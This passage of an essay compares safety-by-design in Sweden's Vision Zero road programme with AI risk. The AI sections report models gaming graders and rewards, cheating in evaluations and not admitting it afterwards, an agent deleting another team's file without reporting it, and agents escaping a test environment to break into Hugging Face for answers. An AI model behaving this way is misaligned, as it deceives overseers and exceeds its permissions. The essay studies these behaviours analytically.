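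System safety engineers can accept that the model matters. Dobbe wants designers to derive requirements for the model from the needs of the whole system, and a model that fails to meet them is a hazard like any other. Under Vision Zero, carmakers still had to build good brakes. The two kinds of work can also complement each other. The stronger models lost less usefulness under CaMeL, so improving models makes strict designs more practical.

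The objection is strongest when the model's words are the whole product. If someone asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a lump, the company can't take back the answer the way it can restore a file deleted within the past 30 days, and no permission setting separates good advice from bad. A filter might catch a few dangerous replies, but most of the safety has to come from the model. The same applies if a model is capable enough to look for ways around its limits, which is a concern for people who prioritize preventing catastrophes.

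In the worked example, halving the agents' error rate prevents 2.5 losses in 10,000 tasks if there are no other precautions, but only a quarter of a loss once 90% of the destructive actions are reversible. A company with no backups should therefore set them up before it pays for a slightly better model. But backups don't make a better model any less useful for preventing leaked secrets or bad medical advice, so a company whose agents mostly handle secrets or give medical advice has much less to gain from redesigning everything around them.

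## The case for putting rare catastrophes first

People who put catastrophes first worry about failures that are rare, enormous and very hard to reverse, such as an AI system helping someone release a deadly virus or permanently escaping its operators' control. These cases offer a harmless option, unlike Foot's trolley problem, where every option kills somebody. An agent that is about to wipe the records of a thousand hospitals, for example, can leave them alone. The difficulty is building an agent that reliably does so.

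Counting past accidents is also a poor guide to these failures. Swedish officials could learn what caused road deaths because there were many deaths to study. Anyone who ranks dangers by how often they have occurred will put a catastrophe that has never happened last. But suppose a failure has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill ten million people. On average it would kill 10,000 people a year, even though about nine centuries out of ten would pass without a death.

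### How a few events can cause most of the harm

Some kinds of loss range from trivial to ruinous, and statisticians often describe them with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is *m*, the chance that a loss is bigger than some size *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. The exponent *a* sets how quickly large losses become rare. When *a* is 3, doubling *x* divides that chance by eight. When *a* is 1.1, doubling *x* divides it by only about 2.1, and people call the distribution heavy-tailed.

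The exponent also fixes how much of the total comes from the worst events. The worst share *q* of events are those above the size *x* at which (*m*/*x*)^*a* equals *q*. Together, the losses above that size make up (*m*/*x*)^(*a* − 1) of the total, provided that *a* is greater than 1. Combining the two expressions gives the share of all loss that the worst events cause:

*q*^(1 − 1/*a*)

| Exponent *a* | Share of loss from the worst 1% of events | Share of loss from the worst 0.1% |
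|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% |

A safety programme that halves every loss except the worst 1% prevents 48% of the harm if the tail exponent is 3, so its managers can largely ignore the tail. If the exponent is 1.1, the same programme prevents only 17%.

A heavy tail also makes a good record less reassuring. With an exponent of 1.1, events rarer than one in 1,000 cause more than half of all the loss, but someone who has recorded 1,000 independent incidents has a 37% chance of never having seen one of these events. In that case, their recorded average loss would be far below the true average. If the exponent *a* is 1 or less, the formula breaks down because the theoretical average is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling because the population is finite, but the average then depends almost entirely on events near that ceiling.

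### Which curve does AI follow?

Nobody knows the exponent for AI, but there is good reason to expect a heavier tail than for road crashes. Road crashes have a fairly thin tail because a car holds only a few people and a crash in Malmö doesn't cause another in Lyon. AI systems have no such natural limit. Thousands of agents can run the same model and share its flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw can use it against all of them on the same day.

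Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also describe a field with heavy tails, sparse data and rapid change. They attribute much of the uncertainty to how developers build AI models. An optimization procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, so developers don't design each part and can't fully explain the result. Touzet and colleagues add that most published estimates of AI risk only measure what models can do. A capability is a source of risk, but estimating that risk also requires working out how the capability would lead to harm, how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be.

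Incident databases can't fill the gap, because the events that matter most to the total haven't happened. People therefore rely on judgment, which can change a lot. David Dalrymple, who until recently ran the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, has lowered his estimate of the chance of AI doom to 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. If doom means that everyone alive dies, and the true chance is only a tenth of his estimate, or 0.5%, the expected loss is still about 40 million lives.

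Expected-loss calculations should make people uneasy, because anyone can use them to win an argument about priorities. If one person guesses that a disaster has a one in 100 chance and another guesses one in a million, their estimates of the expected loss differ by a factor of 10,000, and there is no data to decide between them. Someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a real one. Kroll and colleagues understandably reject the whole framing. Because size alone can't settle where effort should go, people who put catastrophes first also need a plausible account of how one would happen.

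Other industries act without knowing the exponent. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. They want the same for AI, but concede that nobody can yet give strong guarantees about models this opaque, and conclude that researchers urgently need to develop provably safe AI. Their approach is probably the most defensible way to put catastrophes first, because it relies less on guesses about the odds.

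### Harm that nobody can undo

A road death is irreversible for the person who dies, but society can still learn from it, as the Swedish road administration tried to do with its crash investigations. A catastrophe in the strict sense removes the people or institutions that would have learned from it. Less extreme disasters can also leave mistakes that can't be undone. A developer can't recall a powerful model once criminals have copied it, and a laboratory can't recover a virus that has escaped.

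Delaying a release is worth more when the possible damage is permanent. Suppose a company can release a model today or spend a year testing it, and the delay would cost £10 million. There is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw. If engineers could repair the damage for £100 million, the expected cost of releasing now is £5 million, so the company should release. If the same flaw would do £1 billion of permanent damage, the expected cost is £50 million, and the company should wait if testing has more than a one in five chance of finding the flaw.

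That last condition is easy to forget. A delay in which nobody learns anything costs £10 million and leaves the danger where it was.

### Why search makes rare cases common

The best account of how a catastrophe might come about starts from an ordinary observation about targets. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four ways in which this happens. Imagine a company that judges an AI agent by how many customer complaints it closes:

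- The agent's best week was partly luck, so picking it out for its high count also picks out the luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional.
- At normal rates, closing more complaints goes with happier customers. At 10,000 an hour, the agent is closing them unread. This is the extremal kind.
- Complaints get closed because customers are satisfied, and closing one doesn't satisfy anybody. This is the causal kind.
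- Someone with a different goal, perhaps a contractor paid per complaint, splits each complaint into five. This is the adversarial kind.

The first kind is usually mild. If the true value of plans and the error in measuring it are independent and follow the same bell curve, on average half of the winning plan's lead is error. The winner is still better than most of the plans it beat. But if the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't, the winner's lead becomes almost entirely error as more plans are compared.

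*Edge instantiation*, an article on the alignment wiki Arbital, covers the extremal kind in very capable agents. Its central claim is that the highest-scoring solution tends to be a weird extreme, far from what the person who set the goal had in mind. The researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training AI to make humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the way to get the most smiles is to fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The goal didn't specify their size, and more of them fit if they are tiny.

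Obvious fixes tend to leave the problem in another form. In another example from the article, someone asks an agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the building because it scores higher for more water. Its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other agents to carry the water. The owner then gives full marks for four buckets and no extra credit beyond that. The agent still floods the building, because sending endless helpers raises the chance that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

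The more plans a system searches, the more likely it is to find a rare harmful one. Suppose one plan in a million scores well while doing serious harm. Someone who tries a single plan will almost certainly not encounter one of these. A search through ten million randomly drawn plans will find about ten on average, and the chance that it finds none is about one in 22,000. A system that also checks for harm may reject all of them. But if harmful plans score higher than honest ones because they skip some of the work, a system that selects only by score will choose one of them.

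Suppose 1% of a roadside barrier is missing. A driver who falls asleep is about as likely to leave the road there as anywhere else, so the barrier stops roughly 99 cars in 100. An agent searching for a way through would use the gap every time, so the rest of the barrier would make no difference.

*Edge instantiation* presents all this as a hypothesis about advanced agents, and says the problem is much less severe in weaker ones. It also assumes that a capable system could have almost any goal, including one that ignores what people meant. That assumption looks less natural than it once did, because today's language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A model asked to fill a cauldron will generally understand that the person doesn't want a flood. The important question is whether training still gives such models a habit of looking for loopholes.

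### Do current models look for gaps?

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automated, scores a model's attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the model so that it scores higher. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell which the model has learned by watching it.

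Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

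| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The researchers also tried harmless conflicts, such as whether code should use double quotation marks, on 14 coding tests. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader, but it changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone. In a separate experiment, training a smaller OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

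Carelessness does not explain why the model broke its promise, because a careless model would have broken it about equally often whichever documents it had read. But the task offered two obvious options, so the experiment shows that the model followed the reward, not that it searched widely for strange plans. The experiment also used versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, all from a single training run. The trend is therefore worrying evidence about what this kind of training does, but much weaker evidence about how any product behaves.

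Tests of released models come closer to search. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its cybersecurity tests of advanced models for cheating. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within rules about what it may attack. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, another AI model read the records and flagged actions that broke the rules. All five models tried to cheat, each in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results. The monitoring model misses some cases, so the real rates are probably higher.

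One of the tasks was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. A model kept looking for a way to the answer until it set off a security alert in the institute's own systems, though it did no damage. This looks much more like the agent with the cauldron than like a driver drifting out of lane. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they didn't reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. But more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on training, which developers can improve.

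In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The figures give the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
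| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, which supports AISI's point about training and suggests that cheating isn't inevitable. The best model's low rate is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognize a test and then behave as they predict the evaluator would like. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that models can't learn them in training, but a model may still detect that it is being tested.

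Two cases show how much the label of cheating covers. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. Narrower permissions or a bin for deleted files would have prevented or undone the deletion, as with any ordinary error. In the second case, which was real, limits were already in place and the agents got past them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives this as a prominent example of cheating.

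*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small things predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that lends this some support: models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. But the deleted file and the break-in at Hugging Face differ so much that a single cheating rate can't forecast both well. A developer could halve the rate by stopping the careless deletions without making the break-ins any less likely.

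### What a determined search can do

An agent that looks for gaps is a catastrophic danger only if it can get through important ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which the institute had deliberately left a way in. AISI found that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

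AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of the first tests, run with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
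|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. Experts had reviewed the network's design and had not deliberately left any gaps, but these two models found one in every run they completed. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still worry a defender.

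Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it, so the test provides no evidence about whether a model could stay hidden from people looking for it. The network was also smaller than most company networks, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, since other methods might get better results from the same models.

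OpenAI puts both models in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". A model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating.

These models attacked the network because AISI told them to, so the test is strong evidence that they can deliberately search for gaps but very little evidence that they would do so uninvited. However, AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Multiplying these findings together would not give a probability of catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues would point out that a capability is only the beginning of a path to harm, and that nobody has estimated the later steps with any precision.

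### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky has drawn the most drastic conclusion from arguments like these. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from 2022, he argued that people will have to align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first critical attempt. They may have thousands of attempts with weaker systems, but those are not critical, because people survive the failures. The argument needs roughly four premises:

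1. Above some level of capability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
2. If it did, nobody would get a second attempt.
3. Developers can't fully test their methods beforehand, because weaker systems don't behave in the same way as dangerous ones.
4. Somebody will build a dangerous system fairly soon, even if the most careful developers hold back.

The second premise follows from the first, which is a big claim. The Zero Energy result supports only a small part of that claim, because breaking into an unwatched network falls far short of killing everyone. The fourth premise depends on politics, and governments could make it false.

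The case depends mostly on the third point, which *Edge instantiation* explains using the example of smiles. A weak system whose goal is to produce smiles can do so only by making people happy, so its developers see what they hoped for. It switches to microscopic smiley faces only once it can make them. *Unforeseen maximum*, a companion article, traces such failures to the difference between the options a programmer thinks of and those the AI will consider. The late version of o3 is a modest real example. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nine times out of ten, and a tester who saw only those runs would have thought it trustworthy.

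One reply is that developers can approach the dangerous level gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, experience with one should mostly carry over to the next. The Zero Energy results count against this reply but don't refute it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, and its successor succeeded in every completed run a few months later. But on the earlier 32-step network, testers could watch models get further, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Gradual release gives useful warning if testers measure partial progress and developers leave enough time between models for people to act on it. Neither condition is guaranteed, and AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer.

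Optimists also reasonably expect warning signs, since the break-in at Hugging Face was an obvious one. Yudkowsky's supporters worry about how developers will respond. *Edge instantiation* predicts that developers will fix the visible problem, see it disappear and wrongly conclude that they have dealt with its cause. Højmark and colleagues raise a similar concern. If a developer trains a reward-seeker not to cheat, it may learn only that cheating goes unrewarded in that setting. But their experiment also exposed a motive that ordinary testing had not revealed. Warning signs are much more useful when researchers have tools like this to find their causes.

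A third reply relies on having several defences. An AI system trying to do irreversible harm would have to get past all of them, probably without anyone noticing its failed attempts. Defences that share a flaw are weaker than they look, and an agent that searches is likely to find that flaw. But defenders can search too. If a model can find a way into a network for $168, the network's owner can pay the same amount to find it first. This works best for software that engineers can repair in an afternoon. A water company that needs two years to replace its control equipment will know about a flaw long before it can fix it.

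The word "first" is also a problem. If each dangerous system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first probably won't cause one, but after 50 systems with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. People would therefore have to keep succeeding, which is in some ways worse than Yudkowsky's picture, but also more hopeful, because defences could improve between systems.

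None of the replies defeats the argument, but together they make its conclusion much less certain than Yudkowsky believes. Someone who gave the first, third and fourth premises a 50% chance each, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all three hold at 12.5%. If developers then had a 50% chance of getting the first critical attempt right, the risk of disaster would be about 6%. These inputs are guesses, and a reader could easily defend others that put the risk ten times lower, at about 0.6%, but few engineers would let anyone board a plane with that chance of crashing.

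## What happened to road deaths

Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, but governments have counted road deaths for decades, and those counts can show whether designing for mistakes saves lives. The best evidence comes from a type of country road that Sweden started building in 1998.

### A cable down the middle

In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,500 km of 13-metre-wide main roads, with one lane in each direction and broad hard shoulders. These roads made up 3.5% of the national network by length, but almost 100 people a year died on them, about a quarter of all deaths on national roads. In *Results*, Vadeby attributes more than 70% of the deaths to head-on crashes and cars that ran off the road.

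Turning all these roads into motorways would have cost far too much. The Swedish road administration instead ran a steel cable barrier along the middle and fitted three lanes around it. Berdica, Bergh and Carlsson, in *2+1 roads with cable barriers*, describe how this fits into the existing 13-metre width. The barrier stands in a central strip 1.5 metres wide. One side has two lanes of 3.25 metres, the other has a single lane of 3.5 metres, and each edge keeps a shoulder of 0.75 metres. The middle lane changes direction every 1 to 2.5 kilometres, so drivers on both sides can overtake without entering the path of oncoming traffic. Engineers call this a 2+1 road. They usually also cleared trees and rocks from the roadside and added side barriers where leaving the road would be dangerous.

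The first trial opened in June 1998 on 32 km of the E4 north of Gävle. Critics inside and outside the administration worried that a single broken-down lorry would block a one-lane stretch, and that crews would have to repair the barrier constantly. *Median Barriers*, published by Trafikverket, the agency that now runs Sweden's main roads, describes "considerable scepticism". But the engineers reviewed 41 earlier crashes on this road that had killed or badly injured someone, and judged that a barrier could have made 27 of them less severe.

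By July 2003 the administration had opened 25 such sections, 380 km in all, on roads closed to cyclists and slow vehicles. Berdica and colleagues compared the number of injuries there with the number the administration's model predicted for ordinary roads carrying the same traffic.

| | Predicted without the barrier | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 28.3 | 2 |
| Deaths and severe injuries | 110.6 | 54 |
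| All injuries | 369 | 346 |

The number of people hurt barely changed, but far fewer of them died or suffered severe injuries. Only one of the 54 worst injuries came from a head-on crash. Most of the rest happened when a single vehicle ran off the road or one car hit another from behind, and a barrier in the middle of the road does little to prevent either.

Crashes became more common. On the nine sections with complete records, the crash rate was about 45% higher than on ordinary roads of the same type, mostly because drivers hit the cable. The E4 trial alone had 300 cable strikes in about five years. Half of them happened between December and March, when the road carried only about a quarter of its yearly traffic. In 1995, a driver who skidded on ice might have crossed an empty lane and driven home, or hit an oncoming lorry. After 1998, the same driver would have hit the cable, usually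 damaging the car's wing. Repairing the barrier cost roughly 65,000 kronor per kilometre each year, or about $9,000 at the time.

Two people died where 28 deaths had been predicted, but this 93% reduction probably overstates the effect. With so few deaths, the true reduction could have been as small as about 75%. The prediction also assumed uncleared roadsides, although most of these roads already had some clearing. After allowing for that clearing, the reduction in deaths and severe injuries was 46%, not 51%. Berdica and colleagues made some allowance for chance and expected a long-term reduction in deaths of 65–75%. By mid-2004, with almost 1,000 km open, the fatality rate was about 80% lower than before and the rate of deaths and severe injuries about 55% lower.

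### The final figures

The Swedish road research institute, VTI, published its last evaluation of the programme in 2009. Vadeby, a researcher there, reports that deaths fell by 77%. Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 51% on roads with a 110 km/h limit and by 63% on roads with a 90 km/h limit. *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, by iRAP, a charity that rates the safety of roads, reproduces the more detailed results.

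| Type of 2+1 road | Speed limit, km/h | Fall in deaths and serious injuries | Fall between junctions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, no cyclists or slow vehicles | 110 | 57% | 56% |
| Barrier, no cyclists or slow vehicles | 90 | 62% | 66% |
| Barrier, open to all traffic | 110 | 39% | 46% |
| Barrier, open to all traffic | 90 | 63% | 74% |
| Painted line, no barrier | 90 | 31% | 39% |

The last two rows help to show the effect of the barrier itself, because both kinds of road have three lanes and the same speed limit. The roads with a barrier had 45% fewer deaths and serious injuries per kilometre driven than the ones with only paint. Unlike a painted line, which only warns attentive drivers, the cable also stops drivers who have fallen asleep. Sweden had few painted roads, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the difference fits this explanation well. Widening the road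 to two lanes each way, which critics had asked for, added no clear further benefit.

Drivers lost very little time. Average car speeds rose by about 2 km/h on the rebuilt roads with a 90 km/h limit, though in heavy traffic the roads could carry about 15% fewer vehicles than before. Motorcyclists' risk of death or serious injury was 40–50% lower on these roads, according to Trafikverket (2019), although they had feared that the cable would injure them. The administration had found a cheap measure in this case, whereas economists who objected to Vision Zero expected safety to become steadily more expensive. Engineers had discussed the idea since at least 1973, but earlier planners had passed it over.

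### Was it just bad luck running out?

As with the roundabouts, a road rebuilt after a run of bad years would probably have improved somewhat anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. There was a real risk that this made the first barrier look more effective than it was, because the administration had put it on a stretch with many fatal crashes.

The early studies mostly avoided the problem by comparing each rebuilt road with the normal rate for roads of its type instead of with its own past, so a few unlucky years before the rebuild could not inflate the result. But the chosen roads may never have been typical. The studies understated the benefit if the administration picked roads that were more dangerous than average, and overstated it if the roads were unusually straight and well kept.

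Vadeby and Björketun (2016), in *Säker framkomlighet*, used a stronger design. They studied narrower 2+1 roads, which the administration had rebuilt from roads about nine metres wide, and followed 15 sections before and after the work. Between junctions, 70 people died or suffered serious injuries before the rebuild and eight afterwards. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Traffic before the rebuild came to 1,871 million kilometres (counted in pairs of axles, so that a car counts once), which gives 0.0374 deaths and serious injuries per million kilometres.
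2. Traffic afterwards came to 1,054 million kilometres, which gives 0.0076. The raw reduction is 80%.
3. Deaths and serious injuries on state-run country roads in general had fallen to 71% of their earlier level by then. Dividing the ratio of the two rates by 0.71 removes this background improvement and leaves a reduction of 71%.
4. Correcting for regression to the mean leaves the figure at 71%.

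The last correction changed almost nothing because these roads had been only slightly worse than normal before the work. The estimate is still rough, because its 95% range runs from about 50% to 92% and the police reported injuries poorly in the final year. But the administration had also raised the speed limit from 90 to 100 km/h on 14 of the 15 sections, which should have made the roads more dangerous.

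In such small samples, a single crash can change the result considerably. In 2012 a driver whom the police suspected of drinking crashed at a junction, and six people were seriously injured. Deaths and serious injuries fell by 44% if junctions and this crash are included, and by 62% without the crash. The study's summary gives the higher figure. Leaving the crash out is reasonable when measuring what the barrier does, since the barrier must have gaps at junctions. But a council's junctions will also have drunk drivers, so a council deciding whether the barrier is worth the money should look at the lower figure too.

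These studies are about as convincing as road-safety evidence gets without a randomized trial. The effect is large, appears on both wide and narrow roads, and remains after the corrections. The crashes that disappeared are the ones a barrier should prevent.

### Speed limits and cameras

Sweden also changed the speed limits on many country roads in 2008 and 2009, raising some and lowering others. Vadeby reports that the whole reform saved 17 lives a year, 14 of them on roads where the limit fell from 90 to 80 km/h. Serious injuries fell by 16 a year on 2+1 roads where the limit went from 110 to 100, and rose by 15 a year on motorways where it went from 110 to 120. Harm moved in the same direction as the limit in all three groups, which would be hard to explain by a recession, safer cars or anything else that affected the whole country.

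Where the administration installed cameras, average speeds fell by 4.3%, deaths by 30%, and deaths and serious injuries together by 25%. Cameras slowed the fastest drivers most, which may be why deaths fell so much more than average speed. But authorities tend to put cameras on roads with bad crash records, so some of the 30% drop could be due to chance unless the evaluators corrected for this.

Cameras work by making drivers behave better, so they belong as much to the older tradition of rules and punishment as to safety by design. Vision Zero never abandoned enforcement, and Swedish officials still need it. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* reports that 54% of traffic on state roads keeps to the speed limit, against a target of 80%.

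### Sweden since 1997

Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997, the year its parliament adopted Vision Zero. In 2025 it had 203, the fewest since the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). Deaths fell by more than 60% even though the population grew. The count has excluded suicides since 2010, but there were only 21 on the roads in 2024, so this change explains very little of the fall.

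The fall was uneven. Deaths rose for the first few years, to 591 in 2000. They dropped quickly later that decade, but then the decline almost stopped. There were 204 deaths in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and 203 in 2025.

The Swedish government wants to halve deaths by 2030 from their 2017–2019 average, which means at most 133. An EU goal would allow only 110. To get from 203 to 133 in five years, deaths would have to fall by about 8% a year, but last year they fell by 5%. Sweden's new action plan for 2026–2030 has more than 300 measures from around 40 organizations, but SAFER (2026), a research centre that contributed to it, says that "progress is not fast enough". At a meeting in May, officials from the agencies involved said that several targets would need work at a pace that is hard to achieve in practice, according to the minutes (Mörk, 2026, *GNS möte nr 2 2026*).

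Part of the remaining work is to separate oncoming traffic on more roads. About 85% of traffic on fast state roads is now on roads that separate the two directions, and Trafikverket wants 96%. But a growing share of those killed are people a central barrier can't help. Nearly half of those killed in 2025 were not in a car, lorry or bus, and cyclist deaths have not fallen in about 15 years.

The figures for serious injuries look worse. An estimated 5,000 people suffered lasting injuries in traffic in 2025, about 5% more than the year before, while the target for 2030 is 2,800. Cyclists make up more than half of the injured, and about 80% of their crashes involve nobody else. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, because hospitals no longer need a patient's consent to register an injury. The growing number of electric scooters may also explain some of it, which would be more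 worrying. Swedish engineers spent two decades protecting people in cars from each other, and have done much less to protect cyclists from falls on badly maintained paths.

### How much of the fall came from the roads?

The 2+1 road was Sweden's most successful road design, but on a rough calculation it accounts for less than a quarter of the national fall in road deaths. Almost 100 people a year died on the 13-metre roads before the programme. If the administration had rebuilt every kilometre and cut deaths by 77%, it would have saved about 77 lives a year, while Sweden's total fell by 338. The true share is probably well under a quarter, because safer cars would have saved some of the same people anyway. Barriers on narrower roads, roundabouts and lower speed limits also saved lives, but their effects can't simply be added up, because a lower speed limit and a barrier can each prevent the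 same death.

Safer cars probably reduced deaths at least as much as safer roads did. At the meeting in May, the Swedish insurer Folksam estimated that better crash protection has cut the risk of death by 85% since the 1980s. It also estimated that airbags reduce the risk of injury in a frontal crash by 60–70%, and that automatic braking prevents about 40% of collisions with other cars. Drivers replace their cars gradually, so these improvements spread over decades. Under Vision Zero, carmakers are among the designers responsible for safety, so the improvements are still evidence for safety by design. They are much weaker evidence for Swedish policy, since carmakers sold the same models in countries without Vision Zero.

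Better emergency care must have saved some people too, but its effect is harder to measure. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, mentions research in which giving patients blood before they reached hospital reduced deaths among those with severe bleeding by 37%. Only some crash victims bleed that badly, so the effect on the national death toll would be much smaller.

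Recessions also reduce road deaths, partly because young people, who have the most crashes, drive less when they are short of money. Swedish deaths fell from 471 in 2007 to 266 in 2010, the steepest drop since Vision Zero began. The financial crisis, the new speed limits and the change in how officials counted suicides all came in those three years. The limits saved about 17 lives a year and the recount removed roughly 20 deaths, so most of the drop had other causes. In a study of 14 countries, the International Transport Forum attributed about two thirds of the fall in deaths after 2008 to the economic downturn.

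The most awkward comparison for supporters of Vision Zero is with Sweden's own past. Swedish road deaths fell from 1,307 in 1970 to 541 in 1997, an average fall of 3.2% a year. If that rate had continued, Sweden would have had about 217 deaths in 2025, only 14 more than it did. It is hard to see from the national total alone that anything special happened in 1997.

Vision Zero may still have helped. The earlier fall came partly from measures that a country can introduce only once, such as seat belt laws. Progress had slowed before 1997, which was one reason for trying something new. Each further percentage cut gets harder once the easiest measures have been used, so keeping up the old rate for another 28 years may have been an achievement. But that argument depends on a guess about what would have happened without Vision Zero, which can't be checked using the national figures.

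Wendy Weijermars and Fred Wegman estimated in 2011 that measures under the Dutch Sustainable Safety programme had reduced road deaths in 2007 by about 30% compared with what would have happened without them. They based this on the effects of individual measures, including enforcement. That is a better method than fitting a trend to total national deaths, but it can go wrong if the individual effects overlap or if evaluators studied the measures mainly in places where they worked well.

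### How other countries compare

| | Latest figure | Deaths per million people | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 203 in 2025 | 19 | Down 5% in a year |
| Norway | 98 in January–October 2026 | About 21 a year at that pace | Highest in ten years |
| Netherlands | 675 in 2024 | 38 | Up 18% since 2013 |
| European Union | 19,350 in 2025 | 43 | Down 3% in a year |
| United States | 36,640 in 2025 (estimate) | 107 | Down 7% in a year |

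The EU total comes from the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026), and the American one from Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026). Sweden had the lowest death rate in the EU in 2025, followed by Denmark, according to FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026).

The safest countries are not necessarily the ones improving fastest. EU road deaths have fallen by 15% since 2019, according to ETSC's *New EU figures show 3% dip in road deaths* (2026), while Sweden's have fallen by about 8%. In 2025 alone, Estonia cut its deaths by 38% and Greece by 22%. Greece started from a much worse position, which makes cheap improvements easier to find, and Estonia is so small that its total varies a lot from year to year.

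Norway adopted Vision Zero soon after Sweden and had only 80 road deaths in 2021. By 1 October 2026 it had 95 for the year, the most in ten years, according to preliminary figures in *Ulykker på veiene* (Sundby, 2026). *Flere dør i trafikken* (Rizvi, 2026) gives the official total up to the end of October as 98. Norway's rate for 2026 is still close to Sweden's and far below the EU's. When a country expects about 100 deaths a year, chance alone can easily move the total by ten or twenty, so a single good or bad year is a poor basis for judging the policy.

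The Dutch rise is harder to dismiss because it has lasted. Road deaths in the Netherlands rose from 570 in 2013 to more than 670 in 2024. More than a third of those who died in 2024 were cyclists, many of them old. A country can build the safest roads it knows how to and still see deaths rise if its people get older and buy faster bicycles. Under the Safe System approach, designers are supposed to respond to such changes, but the Dutch figures suggest that they haven't yet done enough.

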